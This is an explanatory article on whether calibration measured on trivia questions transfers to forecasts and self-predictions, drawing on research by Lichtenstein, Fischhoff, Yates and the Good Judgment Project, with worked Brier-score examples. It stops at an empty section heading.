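# Does calibration on trivia questions carry over to forecasts and self-predictions?

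## What is calibration, and what would it mean for it to carry over?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the things they judge turn out to be true. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of fifty days, those forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on forty of the days, but not if it rains on only thirty. The idea applies to anyone who can put a number on a belief, and also to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can write a probability next to an answer. In meteorology it dates back to at least 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, argued that each weather prediction should come with a number (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976, *Calibration of Probabilities*).

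Most laboratory research on calibration has used general-knowledge questions, which are more convenient than weather forecasts. Researchers ask people, for example, whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970, and how sure they are of their answer. The correct answers are in an almanac, a volunteer can get through 200 questions in a session, and researchers can score them immediately. Outside the laboratory, people need probabilities for questions such as whether a project will finish on time or whether they will keep to a plan they made in January, and hardly ever for trivia. A trivia score is informative about those questions only if calibration carries over to them.

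### Facts, events and one's own conduct

A factual question already has an answer when someone asks it. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) gives a typical example, which is whether London or New York is farther north. A forecasting question is about an event that has not happened yet. In a 1982 study, Wright and Wisudha asked people whether at least one national leader would die during the next 30 days. A self-prediction is about the predictor's own later performance or behaviour. In 1974, G. F. Pitz asked his students, a week before the final exam, what grade they would get in his course.

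For a language model, the line between fact and forecast is its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing. Predicting the result of an election held a month after the cutoff is still forecasting for the model, even though the election is in the past for the person asking, unless the model has received information about the result some other way.

### The measures

On each of $N$ occasions, indexed by $i$, a person states a probability $f_i$ that a claim is true. The outcome $d_i$ is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. A bar over a letter means an average.

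In the usual trivia test, a person picks one of two answers and then states a probability between 50% and 100% that the pick is right. Forecasts are often stated instead as a probability from 0 to 100% that an event will happen. Before comparing the two, a researcher has to convert, for example, a 10% chance that something happens into a 90% chance that it doesn't. Otherwise, a forecaster who is rightly sure that most of the listed events won't happen would look extremely underconfident.

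Overconfidence is the mean stated probability of being right minus the proportion actually right, when that difference is positive:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \bar f - \bar d$$

When the difference is negative, the person is underconfident. This is the simplest measure, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Someone who is right 70% of the time when they say 60%, and 80% of the time when they say 90%, scores zero for overconfidence if they use the two numbers equally often.

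Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't let those errors cancel. Sort the judgments into bins of similar probability, say 50–59%, 60–69% and so on. In each bin $b$, holding $n_b$ judgments, take the gap between the mean stated probability and the proportion true, and ignore its sign. Then average the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar f_b - \bar d_b\bigr|$$

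The person in the last paragraph has an ECE of 0.10. Researchers who study language models often use this measure, but Lichtenstein and colleagues credit Adams and Adams with introducing the same weighted average in 1961, under the name "mean absolute discrepancy score".

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also tends to make people look worse calibrated on a short test than on a long one, because chance produces a gap in every bin and gaps in either direction add to the total. Yates and colleagues had this problem with a squared version of the measure. Their Japanese students had answered 75 questions and the American and Chinese participants only 29 in common, so the researchers scored the Japanese students on random sets of 29 before comparing the groups. The same precaution applies to comparing 500 trivia answers with 40 forecasts.

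Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, means giving higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that don't. The most direct measure is the mean probability a person gave to things that turned out true minus the mean they gave to things that turned out false. A judge can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose it rains on 40% of days in a town. A forecaster who says "40%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Another forecaster says 70% on half of the days and 10% on the other half, and it rains on 70% and 10% of them respectively. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and the forecasts are far more useful because they show which days are more likely to be rainy.

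The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, does tell these two forecasters apart:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(f_i - d_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always states the base rate (the overall frequency of rain) scores 0.24, and the more useful forecaster scores 0.15.

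The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take this score apart. Group the judgments by the probability stated, so that $n_j$ judgments share the value $f_j$ and a proportion $\bar d_j$ of them turn out true. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \bar d(1-\bar d)\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j(\bar d_j-\bar d)^2\;+\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j(f_j-\bar d_j)^2$$

The opening term, $\bar d(1-\bar d)$, depends only on how often the things judged turn out true. In a trivia test that means how many answers the person got right. The middle term is discrimination, which lowers the score, and the last is calibration error, which raises it. In the town, both forecasters start from 0.24 and have no calibration error, and the whole difference between them is 0.09 of discrimination. (Murphy's middle term is indifferent to direction. A forecaster who said 10% on precisely the days it rained would get full marks for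 discrimination, and would pay for it in calibration.)

Real groups can have similar Brier scores but differ in calibration and discrimination. Yates and colleagues gave the same 29 general-knowledge questions to 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, and to 44 students in Michigan. The pooled Brier scores were 0.226 and 0.220. The Beijing group had about twice the calibration error (0.029 against 0.014), but its better discrimination (0.021 against 0.013) offset most of the difference. Which group seems better at judging its own knowledge therefore depends on whether one looks at calibration or discrimination.

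### One person, two tests

Suppose that someone answers 100 factual questions, says 80% each time, and gets 80 right. Overconfidence is zero and so is ECE. The Brier score is

$$0.80 \times (0.8-1)^2 + 0.20 \times (0.8-0)^2 = 0.16$$

The same person then makes 100 forecasts, again at 80% each, and 65 come true. Now they are overconfident by 15 points, their ECE is 0.15, and their Brier score is

$$0.65 \times 0.04 + 0.35 \times 0.64 = 0.25$$

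which is what they would have scored by saying 50% every time. The forecasts do contain some knowledge, since 65 right is better than a coin would do, but the overstatement has cost the person all the credit for it.

By Murphy's formula, calibration error accounts for only 0.0225 of the rise from 0.16 to 0.25. The remaining 0.0675, three quarters of the rise, comes from the person getting fewer forecasts right than facts, and it would still be there if they had said a perfectly calibrated 65%. A worse Brier score on forecasts is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that calibration has failed to carry over, because the person might know less about the future and be well aware of it.

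Luck is a poor explanation for the drop from 80 to 65. With 100 independent questions and a true hit rate of 80%, the standard deviation of the number right is 4, so 65 is nearly four standard deviations low. With 20 questions, the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points, and 13 right would prove very little. Lichtenstein and colleagues complained in 1976 that researchers rarely discussed how many judgments a stable estimate needs. Forecasts make the problem worse because they are often not independent. One surprising election, for example, can decide a dozen of them at once.

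### Hard questions and easy ones

People given trivia tests are usually overconfident. In a classic 1977 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, as reported by Yates and colleagues, participants were on average 72.4% certain of their answers to general-knowledge questions, but 63.8% of the answers were correct, an overconfidence of 8.6 points. Later samples show similar or greater overconfidence. *The UK is overconfident* (Egan, 2024) reports a test of 30 true-or-false statements given to a roughly representative sample of 2,024 UK adults, who were on average 83.0% confident and got 67.7% correct.

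Averages like these depend heavily on which questions the researcher chose. When Egan's respondents judged the statement that Will Smith won the 2022 Oscar for Best Actor, 54% got it right, with 74% confidence. For the statement that Benedict Arnold was a US president, 88% got it right, with 78% confidence. So the same population was 20 points overconfident on one item and 10 points underconfident on the other. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or underconfident, on easy ones.

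*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) measured the effect using 500 questions that each compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami. Questions were classed as easy or hard by how far apart the two numbers were, without using participants' answers. The 35 participants got 81.4% of the easy half right and 57.8% of the hard half. Of the 12 people with no training in probability judgment, 10 were underconfident on the easy half, although 11 were overconfident on the test as a whole.

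People's confidence changes too little as their accuracy changes. For each person, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the change in mean confidence between the hard and easy halves of the questions by the change in the proportion answered correctly. The ideal ratio is 1. The untrained group averaged 0.37, and even a group of eight researchers who had worked on probability judgment, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, reached only 0.60. An earlier tally of 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and colleagues shows the same pattern, with accuracy ranging from 43% to 92% and mean confidence from 65% to 86%.

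If a group's confidence barely changes with difficulty, the group will happen to look well calibrated at some level of difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put that level at about 78% correct for untrained participants and about 63% for participants who had received calibration training some months earlier. The trained participants had the best calibration scores of the three groups, but they also got 67% of the test right, which was close to their level. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore cautioned that the trained group may just have been "lucky to receive a test" of the right difficulty.

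A difference in difficulty between two sets of questions can look like a difference in calibration, as happened by accident in Egan's survey. Respondents were randomly assigned one of two lists of statements, which Egan had meant to be equally difficult. They got 65.5% of List A right and 70.2% of List B, but their confidence hardly differed (82.7% and 83.3%). Overconfidence was therefore 17.1 points on List A and 13.1 on List B. If List A had consisted of forecasts and List B of facts, it would have been natural to report that people are worse calibrated about the future, even though the gap came from an unintended difference in difficulty.

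*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) makes a serious case that much of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers measure it. One problem is that confidence on a two-answer question can't go below 50% or above 100%. People who judge their own certainty well but are a bit erratic in turning it into a number can therefore only err upwards at the bottom of the scale and downwards at the top. That alone produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. The second problem is that overconfidence is calculated as confidence minus accuracy, so plotting it against accuracy puts the same measurement error on both axes. If four groups all have a true accuracy and confidence of 75%, but luck in the choice of questions moves measured accuracy to 80% for two groups and 70% for the other two, the first two will look 5 points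 underconfident and the others 5 points overconfident. The data will then show a hard-easy effect even though every group is perfectly calibrated on average. When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies with two-answer general-knowledge questions and controlled for both problems, the effect almost vanished.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the 1980 experiment, because it sorted questions into halves by the gap between two populations, so luck in the answers couldn't affect the sorting. The point about the ends of the scale still applies. Measured overconfidence falls as measured accuracy rises, whether the cause is how people judge their knowledge or how their answers are scored. A difference in calibration between facts and forecasts is therefore meaningful only if the two sets of questions are equally difficult.

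Lichtenstein and colleagues describe two studies that show how difficulty can affect comparisons of calibration. In the first, Pitz had 38 students judge statements about the populations of countries and predict their own grades. Their calibration on the two was visibly different, but Pitz had chosen hard population statements and easy grade questions, so the hard-easy effect alone would predict roughly this result. It is therefore not direct evidence of a difference between facts and self-predictions. The second study tested whether experts have special insight into the limits of their own field by asking psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets, and their calibration did not differ between them.

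Matching for difficulty is harder with forecasts than with trivia, because nobody knows how difficult a set of forecasts was until the events have happened. A researcher can wait for the outcomes and then select factual questions that people answer with the same accuracy. It is better to estimate accuracy on those questions from a separate group of people, because selecting them by the participants' own answers means that some will be chosen because of lucky or unlucky guesses. Researchers may also need to match more than difficulty. Juslin and colleagues also found that hand-picked questions gave different results from questions sampled to represent a whole domain, and difficulty could not account for all of the difference.

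### Three senses of carrying over

Even with well-matched questions, "calibration carries over" can mean three things, and studies that appear to disagree are sometimes about different ones. Group-level match means that average calibration is about the same on two kinds of question. Individual consistency means that the people (or models) who are better calibrated on one kind are also better calibrated on the other. Training transfer means that training on one kind improves calibration on the other.

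None of these implies the others. The table below uses invented figures to show four people's overconfidence, in percentage points, on factual questions and on equally difficult forecasts in two imaginary worlds. The bottom row gives the group's average overconfidence after everyone has trained on factual questions.

| | Factual questions | Forecasts, world A | Forecasts, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
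| Ana | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Carla | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| David | 20 | 10 | 35 |
| Average before training | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Average after factual training | 0 | 10 | 15 |

In world A, the group is overconfident by 10 points on both trivia and forecasts, so the group-level match is perfect, but the correlation between a person's two scores is zero. Ana is perfectly calibrated on trivia and overconfident about the future, while Ben is the reverse. Training removes the group's overconfidence about facts but doesn't change its forecasts. In world B, there is no group-level match, because everyone is 15 points more overconfident about the future than about facts. But the four people rank the same on both tests, and training on facts also reduces overconfidence in their forecasts by 10 points.

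World B is better for someone who wants to judge from a trivia score how far to trust a forecast. Once they know that forecasts run 15 points worse, they can work out each person's overconfidence on forecasts from the trivia test. In world A, they can use trivia scores to work out the group's average, but not to decide whether to listen to Ana or Ben.

A group-level match is fairly simple to test. The same people, or random halves of one sample, answer both kinds of question in the same format and at the same difficulty, and the researcher compares overconfidence and ECE between the two kinds. The test needs many questions, but not many per person.

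Individual consistency is harder to test. Each person has to answer many questions of both kinds, because the test correlates personal scores, and noise in either score pulls the correlation towards zero. Thirty questions are too few to remove much of that noise. Egan classed 16% of respondents as well calibrated because their confidence and accuracy were within 5 points of each other, but on a 30-question test at that level of accuracy, luck alone will shift a person's score by about 8 points either way. Some of that 16% would presumably miss the cutoff on a second test of the same kind, let alone a test of forecasting. The correlation can also be misleadingly high. People who know more tend to look less overconfident on everything, so unless the researcher controls for accuracy, a correlation between two overconfidence scores may only show that knowledge is consistent. *The role of ANS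 acuity and numeracy for the calibration* (Winman, Juslin and colleagues, 2014) reviews several studies, including one by West and Stanovich that has the basic design. It found a statistically significant but low correlation between people's overconfidence on general knowledge and their overconfidence on a motor task.

Testing whether training transfers requires an experiment that randomly assigns some people to train on factual questions and others to no training, then compares how both groups do on forecasts or self-predictions before and after. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is an early example of training on one task and testing on others. Participants completed 11 sessions of 200 judgments each, with detailed feedback after every session. They improved a great deal, nearly all of it after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly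 to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

A positive result in such an experiment may not show that calibration has carried over. Someone who has learned only to subtract ten points from their confidence in every answer will do better on any test where they used to be overconfident, whatever its subject, and this will look like transfer. Something similar seems to have happened to the eight researchers who took the 500-question test. They all knew the literature on overconfidence, and all eight were underconfident, by 6.8 points on average. Their calibration scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of people with no training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that they had overcorrected. So a good test of training transfer should include some easy questions of the second kind, on which untrained people are already underconfident and a blanket cut in confidence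 makes calibration worse.

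## Are people who know the limits of their knowledge also calibrated about the future?

In the early 1980s, psychologists disagreed about the group-level version of this question: whether people in general are as overconfident about future events as they are about almanac facts. The disagreement mattered in practice because decision analysts need probabilities for events, and nearly all the data on calibration came from questions about facts.

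Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence* (1983), the final report on a three-year research contract with the US Office of Naval Research, offers two guesses about how using questions with known answers might distort the results. People may overstate their confidence about a fact because they feel they ought to know it, or understate it because the experimenter has the answer sheet and will notice any exaggeration. Neither applies to a forecast of next month's election, because nobody knows the result yet.

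### A dispute about difficulty

In 1982, George Wright and Wisudha, who asked the question about national leaders, compared people's probabilities for almanac questions with their probabilities for future events. This is very probably the study that Perceptronics criticised without naming. In that study, participants were less overconfident about future events than past ones, but the questions about future events were also easier.

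The hard-easy effect alone could have produced such a gap, even if people judged facts and events in the same way. Among the untrained people who took Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 500-question test, mean confidence rose by only about 0.37 points for every point of accuracy. At that rate, people who were 10 points more accurate about a set of future events than about a set of facts would be about 4 points more confident about the events, and so about 6 points less overconfident.

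Baruch Fischhoff and D. MacGregor tried to remove the problem in three experiments published in 1982. Participants predicted the outcomes of events that would be over within a month, such as elections and sports competitions, and said how confident they were in each prediction. Once the results were in, Fischhoff and MacGregor worked out how difficult the predictions had been. They then selected earlier answers to factual questions of comparable difficulty from their research group's large archive of calibration data.

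The Perceptronics report found "almost no difference whatsoever in response patterns or performance" between forecasts and answers to factual questions. In both, people were right more often when they were more confident, but when confidence doubled from 50% to 100%, the proportion of correct answers rose by perhaps half. Many of the forecasts that people called certain were wrong.

Since the matching made accuracy about equal for forecasts and facts, the result is about confidence. People were about as sure of their forecasts as other people had been of equally hard facts. A month of surprising results would have changed this comparison only slightly. If upsets had lowered accuracy on the forecasts from 70% to 65%, the researchers would have compared them with facts that were 5 points too hard, but confidence responds so weakly to difficulty that this would shift the comparison by only about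 2 points. A bigger weakness in the design is that the archived answers came from different people on different occasions, so any difference between the two groups of volunteers could have hidden a difference between facts and forecasts, or created one.

### Does the same curve mean the same process?

Fischhoff and MacGregor concluded that similar processes determine confidence in forecasts and in general knowledge. Wright disagreed. In papers with Peter Ayton in 1986 and 1987, he argued that forecasting and judging one's own knowledge draw on different psychological processes, so results from almanac questions would not generalise to forecasts.

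Perceptronics listed the steps a person would logically go through to evaluate an answer to a factual question: read the question, consider why someone is asking it, search their memory, consult any other sources, settle on a best guess, weigh the evidence for and against it, and turn the resulting feeling of confidence into a number. Someone asked whether the spleen filters blood or lymph may simply remember. Someone asked who will win next month's election has no answer to remember, and has to work from things like polls and past results. The search and the weighing of evidence could well be different for the two questions, but the last step, turning confidence into a number, looks much the same.

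The research group never completed a theory based on this sequence, and its report called such a theory premature. Fischhoff and MacGregor therefore inferred a common process mainly from the similarity of the results. That inference is weak because two different processes can produce the same average curve.

If answering factual questions and forecasting call on different skills, a person may be well calibrated on one but not the other, even where a group's average overconfidence is the same on both. Testing this requires the same people to do both tasks, so archived answers from other people can't settle it. The question doesn't matter to an analyst who only wants the group average.

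### The same people on trivia and basketball

In *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, Ronis and Yates (1987) had participants give probabilities for the truth of general-knowledge items and for the outcomes of basketball games. Participants picked the right answer more often on general knowledge than on basketball, and their probabilities were more accurate overall. But they were also more overconfident and worse calibrated on general knowledge.

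The hard-easy effect predicts the opposite, that people would be more overconfident about basketball because it was the harder task. If picking winners was 10 points harder, the 0.37 ratio from the earlier experiment would imply about 6 points more overconfidence on the games, but Ronis and Yates found less. Difficulty can't explain the gap, and correcting for it would probably make the gap wider.

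The result also makes Wright and Wisudha's finding harder to dismiss. If the future events in their study were the easier task, Fischhoff and MacGregor's objection explains well why people were less overconfident about them. But it doesn't explain why people were also less overconfident about the future when it was the harder task.

It still doesn't follow that the future itself makes people more cautious, because basketball games also differ from general-knowledge questions in subject. Anyone who follows a sport has seen favourites lose, which is a reason to avoid saying 95% even about a game that has already been played. People have no similar reminder when they answer general-knowledge questions. The way researchers choose questions may matter too. The league schedules the games, but somebody has to pick trivia questions, and Juslin and colleagues found that hand-picked questions give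 different results from representative ones. For a cleaner test of time alone, researchers could ask about games from an earlier season whose results the participants had never heard, and compare those answers with forecasts of similar games still to come. Fischhoff and MacGregor used a wider mix of events than basketball, which may partly explain why they found no difference.

It may seem odd that people could be worse calibrated on general knowledge and still have better probabilities overall. A breakdown of the Brier score that Yates had devised some years earlier makes it clear how this can happen. Let $s$ be discrimination, measured as the gap between a person's mean probabilities for true and false things. Then

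$$\text{Brier} = \bar d(1-\bar d)(1-s)^2 + \text{scatter} + (\bar f-\bar d)^2$$

Scatter is the variation in a person's probabilities that is unrelated to the outcome. If someone's confidence varies between 60% and 100% both when they are right and when they are wrong, that variation is scatter, and it makes the score worse. Ronis and Yates found more scatter on general knowledge than on basketball. The last term is overconfidence (or underconfidence) squared.

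The figures in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern of the experiment.

| | General knowledge | Basketball |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion right | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Mean confidence | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Mean confidence when right | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Scatter | 0.0225 | 0.0100 |
| Overconfidence squared | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.229 |

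Overconfidence and scatter together add 0.0325 to this person's Brier score on general knowledge and only 0.0125 on basketball. But they know more about general knowledge, and their confidence better separates their right answers from their wrong ones there. These two advantages lower their general-knowledge score by about 0.084 relative to basketball, which more than offsets the extra 0.02 from overconfidence and scatter. So a researcher who compared only Brier scores would report that people judge facts better than games, and one who compared only calibration would report the opposite.

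Ronis and Yates also used three methods of asking for the probabilities, one of which happened to give participants an irrelevant cue. The cue raised their confidence, increased their overconfidence and worsened their calibration. The format of the answer matters for forecasts as well. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe describe a study of short-term forecasts, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar in the next two months. In that study, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they stated probabilities than when they stated odds. Calibration could therefore differ between a trivia test in one format and a forecasting test in another because of the format alone.

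### Forecasters who are barely overconfident

The largest body of evidence on people's calibration about the future comes from a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, to improve forecasts of world events. Five research groups competed at first, each with its own volunteers. After two years the agency stopped funding every group except the Good Judgment Project, whose forecasts had been by far the most accurate. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of that group's data, with 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions.

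The forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, mostly because of their most confident forecasts. Those who had training and worked in teams were overconfident by 1 point. On trivia, the participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 study were overconfident by 8.6 points, and the UK adults in Egan's study by 15. The forecasting and trivia studies differ in too many other ways to show that people are better calibrated about geopolitics than about trivia.

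The studies differ first in who took part. Egan's sample was roughly representative of UK adults. Moore and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers then had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests and training exercises. Moore and colleagues paid those who stayed for the whole year and made at least 25 forecasts. Participants made an average of more than 170 forecasts each over the three years. People who volunteer for this much forecasting probably differ from the general public in how much they know about the news and how carefully they use probabilities. Some of them might also have done unusually well on a trivia test.

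The project also trained its forecasters to look at how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It warned them about common biases, including both overconfidence and excessive caution. About an hour of this training halved overconfidence over the following year. People taking trivia tests in a laboratory usually get only a brief explanation of the probability scale, so the training could account for a good part of the gap between the tournament and the trivia studies.

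The tournament also gave forecasters more feedback than a standard trivia test does. Its questions closed throughout the year, so forecasters could find out where they had gone wrong and adjust, and a Brier score rewarded accuracy. The standard trivia test is taken in one sitting, with no results until the end, if at all. A theoretical analysis by Kadane and Lichtenstein, which Perceptronics summarised, suggests that this difference could matter even to an ideal reasoner. A person whose beliefs obey the rules of probability, and who learns every earlier outcome before making the next judgment, should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they think the events are independent.

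Forecasters could also update their forecasts as news came in. They became more accurate, and their confidence rose at about the same rate. This is a point in their favour, since untrained people on trivia tests adjust their confidence far too little when difficulty changes. But the tournament average includes forecasts made when the answer was becoming fairly obvious, and trivia questions don't get easier over time in this way.

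Half a million forecasts also provide less evidence about the 3-point figure than they seem to, because they concern only 344 outcomes. If all the forecasters had favoured the same answer to each question and been right about three quarters of the time, chance would move the proportion of correct answers by about 2.3 points either way. Their disagreement reduces this uncertainty, though questions about related events would increase it. The comparison between trained and untrained forecasters is more reliable, because an unexpected outcome affects both groups.

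The best reason not to attribute this good calibration to the questions being about the future is that other people have also forecast world events and been poorly calibrated. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, found them persistently overconfident and no more accurate than dilettantes forecasting outside their own fields. Moore and colleagues point out that Tetlock's experts had no incentives for accuracy, no training in using probabilities, little practice, and no timely and unambiguous feedback.

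In 1994 Wright and Fergus Bolger proposed that people give poorly calibrated probabilities when the task is hard to learn, when they lack knowledge of the subject or of probability, or when the researcher asks for the numbers in an unfamiliar form. Wright and colleagues list bridge players, weather forecasters and people who predict horse races and interest rates among the groups that researchers have found to be well calibrated, and clinical psychologists and judges of maize among those found to be poorly calibrated. Weather forecasting is close to ideal for learning calibration because forecasters make predictions constantly, soon find out whether it rained, and can't affect the weather. By contrast, a waiter who expects a poor tip and so gives poor service will probably get a poor tip whether or not the original judgment was any good.

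Experience alone doesn't make people well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in a study by Wagenaar and Keren they were no better calibrated than anyone else when judging how often certain hands come up. Wagenaar and Keren suggested that dealers have no reason to pay attention to the outcomes.

On this account, whether a trivia average matches a forecasting average depends on the forecasters. Untrained volunteers who predict a month of assorted events look about as overconfident as people answering trivia. Trained volunteers in a tournament look much better, and Tetlock's experts, who had few of the tournament's advantages, look worse than those volunteers. A trivia average is a reasonable first guess for forecasters who, like the people who took the trivia test, have no training or feedback, but it is a poor guess for other forecasters.

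### Confidence carries over better than calibration

Ronis and Yates found that people who were more confident than others on general knowledge questions were also more confident about basketball games, and this consistency was substantial. The other components of judgment were only weakly consistent, so people's calibration on the trivia questions was a poor predictor of their calibration on the games.

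This fits the low correlation West and Stanovich found between overconfidence on general knowledge and on a motor task. It also fits the idea that all these tasks share the last step in the sequence, turning a feeling into a number. Some people say "90%" where others with the same feeling say "75%", and they carry that habit from one subject to the next.

Stable confidence doesn't produce stable calibration, because calibration also depends on how often the person is right. Suppose Emma always states 70% confidence, Farid 80% and Grace 90%, whatever the question. If all three get 80% of a general-knowledge test right, their calibration errors are 10, 0 and 10 points. If all three get 70% of a set of forecasts right, the errors are 0, 10 and 20. The correlation between their errors on the two tests is zero, even though each person's confidence stayed the same.

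In that example, their overconfidence (which keeps the sign of the error) is still perfectly correlated, since each of them simply moves up by 10 points. That stops being true once people differ in what they know. Suppose that stated confidence varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points and correlates at 0.8 across two tests. Accuracy varies by 8 points as well, but a person's accuracy on one test is unrelated to their accuracy on the other, and to their confidence. The correlation between the two overconfidence scores is then

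$$\frac{0.8 \times 8^2}{8^2 + 8^2} = 0.4$$

The consistency falls by half, even though everyone's confidence is as stable as before. The assumption about accuracy is extreme but not absurd, because knowing which teams play well at home does little to help someone answer a question about the function of the spleen.

Chance also affects measured calibration much more than measured confidence. If someone's stated probabilities vary by about 16 points from one question to the next, their mean confidence on a 30-question test will be within about 3 points of its long-run value, but the proportion they get right will vary by more than 8 points through chance alone. A short test can therefore measure confidence quite well but overconfidence badly, and confidence will look like the more stable trait even if underlying calibration is just as stable.

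For this reason the weak correlations in Ronis and Yates don't prove that there is no general skill of calibration. Noise in both scores shrinks a correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation between people that isn't noise. If a trivia test has a reliability of 0.4 and a forecasting test 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 will show up as

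$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.28$$

which most people would call weak. The practical problem remains, however. An analyst has only the noisy score to go on, and a skill that exists but doesn't show up on a test of affordable length is of little use for choosing forecasters.

There is some evidence that people who refuse to claim certainty are less overconfident about the future. In Fischhoff and MacGregor's experiments, a substantial minority of people never gave any forecast a probability of 100%. They were a little less overconfident than the others, by more than their knowledge could explain. Somewhat more people avoided 100% for future events than for facts, which was the only difference found between the two. In the research group's other experiments, people who never said 100% were sometimes less overconfident than the rest and never more so.

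That is what one would expect if the worst errors are at the top of the scale. Perceptronics gave 80% as a typical accuracy for trivia answers that people claim to be certain of, so anyone who stops at 95% avoids the worst errors, whatever the subject. But the habit of avoiding 100% depends partly on how the question is asked. R. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein found that more people avoided 100% on questions that offered two possible answers than on questions that offered one answer to judge true or false. The second answer presumably reminded them that they could be wrong.

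Other shortcuts for spotting a calibrated person have done no better. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 200 general-knowledge questions to 34 men and 37 women, the two groups did not differ in confidence or calibration. Wright and colleagues report two of their own studies, from 1988 and 1994, in which a person's calibration was unrelated to their coherence, meaning whether their probabilities obey the rules of probability, for instance by adding up to 100% across all the possible outcomes. Coherence would have been a convenient test because it can be checked without waiting for anything to happen.

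### Could a trivia score pick out good forecasters?

Forecasting tournaments usually rank people by Brier score, and a calibration test can only predict the part of that score that comes from calibration. For a group like the one in Moore and colleagues, this part may be small. Being overconfident by 3 points on average adds 0.0009 to a Brier score, while being overconfident by 15 points adds 0.0225, which is enough to matter. Errors in opposite directions add more in both cases. Where training and feedback have already removed most of the overconfidence, good forecasters must differ from mediocre ones mainly in what they know and how well they distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. Trivia calibration could be more useful among people with no training, whose overconfidence is larger and probably varies more.

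Even if trivia scores predicted forecasting tournament results, the reason might be knowledge rather than calibration, since people who know more about politics also tend to make better political forecasts. To separate the two, a researcher would have to give each person a few hundred trivia questions and a few hundred forecasting questions. The researcher could then compare people who got the same number of trivia questions right and check whether those who were better calibrated on trivia were also better calibrated on the forecasts.

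For now, the most useful part of a person's trivia results may be their mean confidence. Suppose a candidate was 85% confident on a trivia test and got 85% right, while most people who took the test were 75% confident. The candidate's perfect calibration score depends on knowing a lot of trivia, but their habit of stating higher probabilities than other people will probably carry over to forecasts. If they forecast something they know no better than anyone else, that habit is likely to make them more overconfident than others.

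## Does practising on trivia make people better calibrated forecasters?

If people carry a habit of overstating their confidence from trivia to forecasts, they might be able to unlearn it by practising on trivia. This would give them faster feedback than practising on elections, because they could answer 200 almanac questions and check the results the same afternoon instead of waiting months for each result. At least one company sells a course built on this idea.

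### A training session

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiments, a trainee answered 200 general-knowledge questions, stating after each one the probability that the answer was right. The trainer then worked out how often the trainee had been right at each level of confidence. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Stated probability | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
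| 50% | 50 | 26 (52%) |
| 60% | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 70% | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| 90% | 30 | 22 (73%) |
| 100% | 30 | 24 (80%) |

This trainee is 7 points overconfident, and nearly all of the overconfidence is in the bottom three rows. The trainer would go over the results with them for five to ten minutes, and the obvious advice would be to stop saying 100%. Then the trainee would answer another 200 questions.

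Trainees learned nearly everything from the first round. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff cut the training from eleven sessions to three, people learned just as quickly, and the improvement again carried over only partly to other tasks. The speed suggests that trainees mainly learned that when they felt 100% sure, they were right about 80% of the time. One session is hardly long enough to get better at weighing evidence about magazine circulations and the spleen.

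Software can now provide calibration training. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes an app with thousands of questions on trivia, simple maths, politics and other subjects, which scores each answer immediately and plots the user's calibration curve. But automated feedback doesn't always improve calibration. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments in which 610 and 871 people judged which of two cities had the larger population. Some participants got a score after every answer and were told after each block of questions how over- or underconfident they had been. Their calibration didn't improve, even on further questions of the same kind.

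### Learning about oneself and learning about the subject

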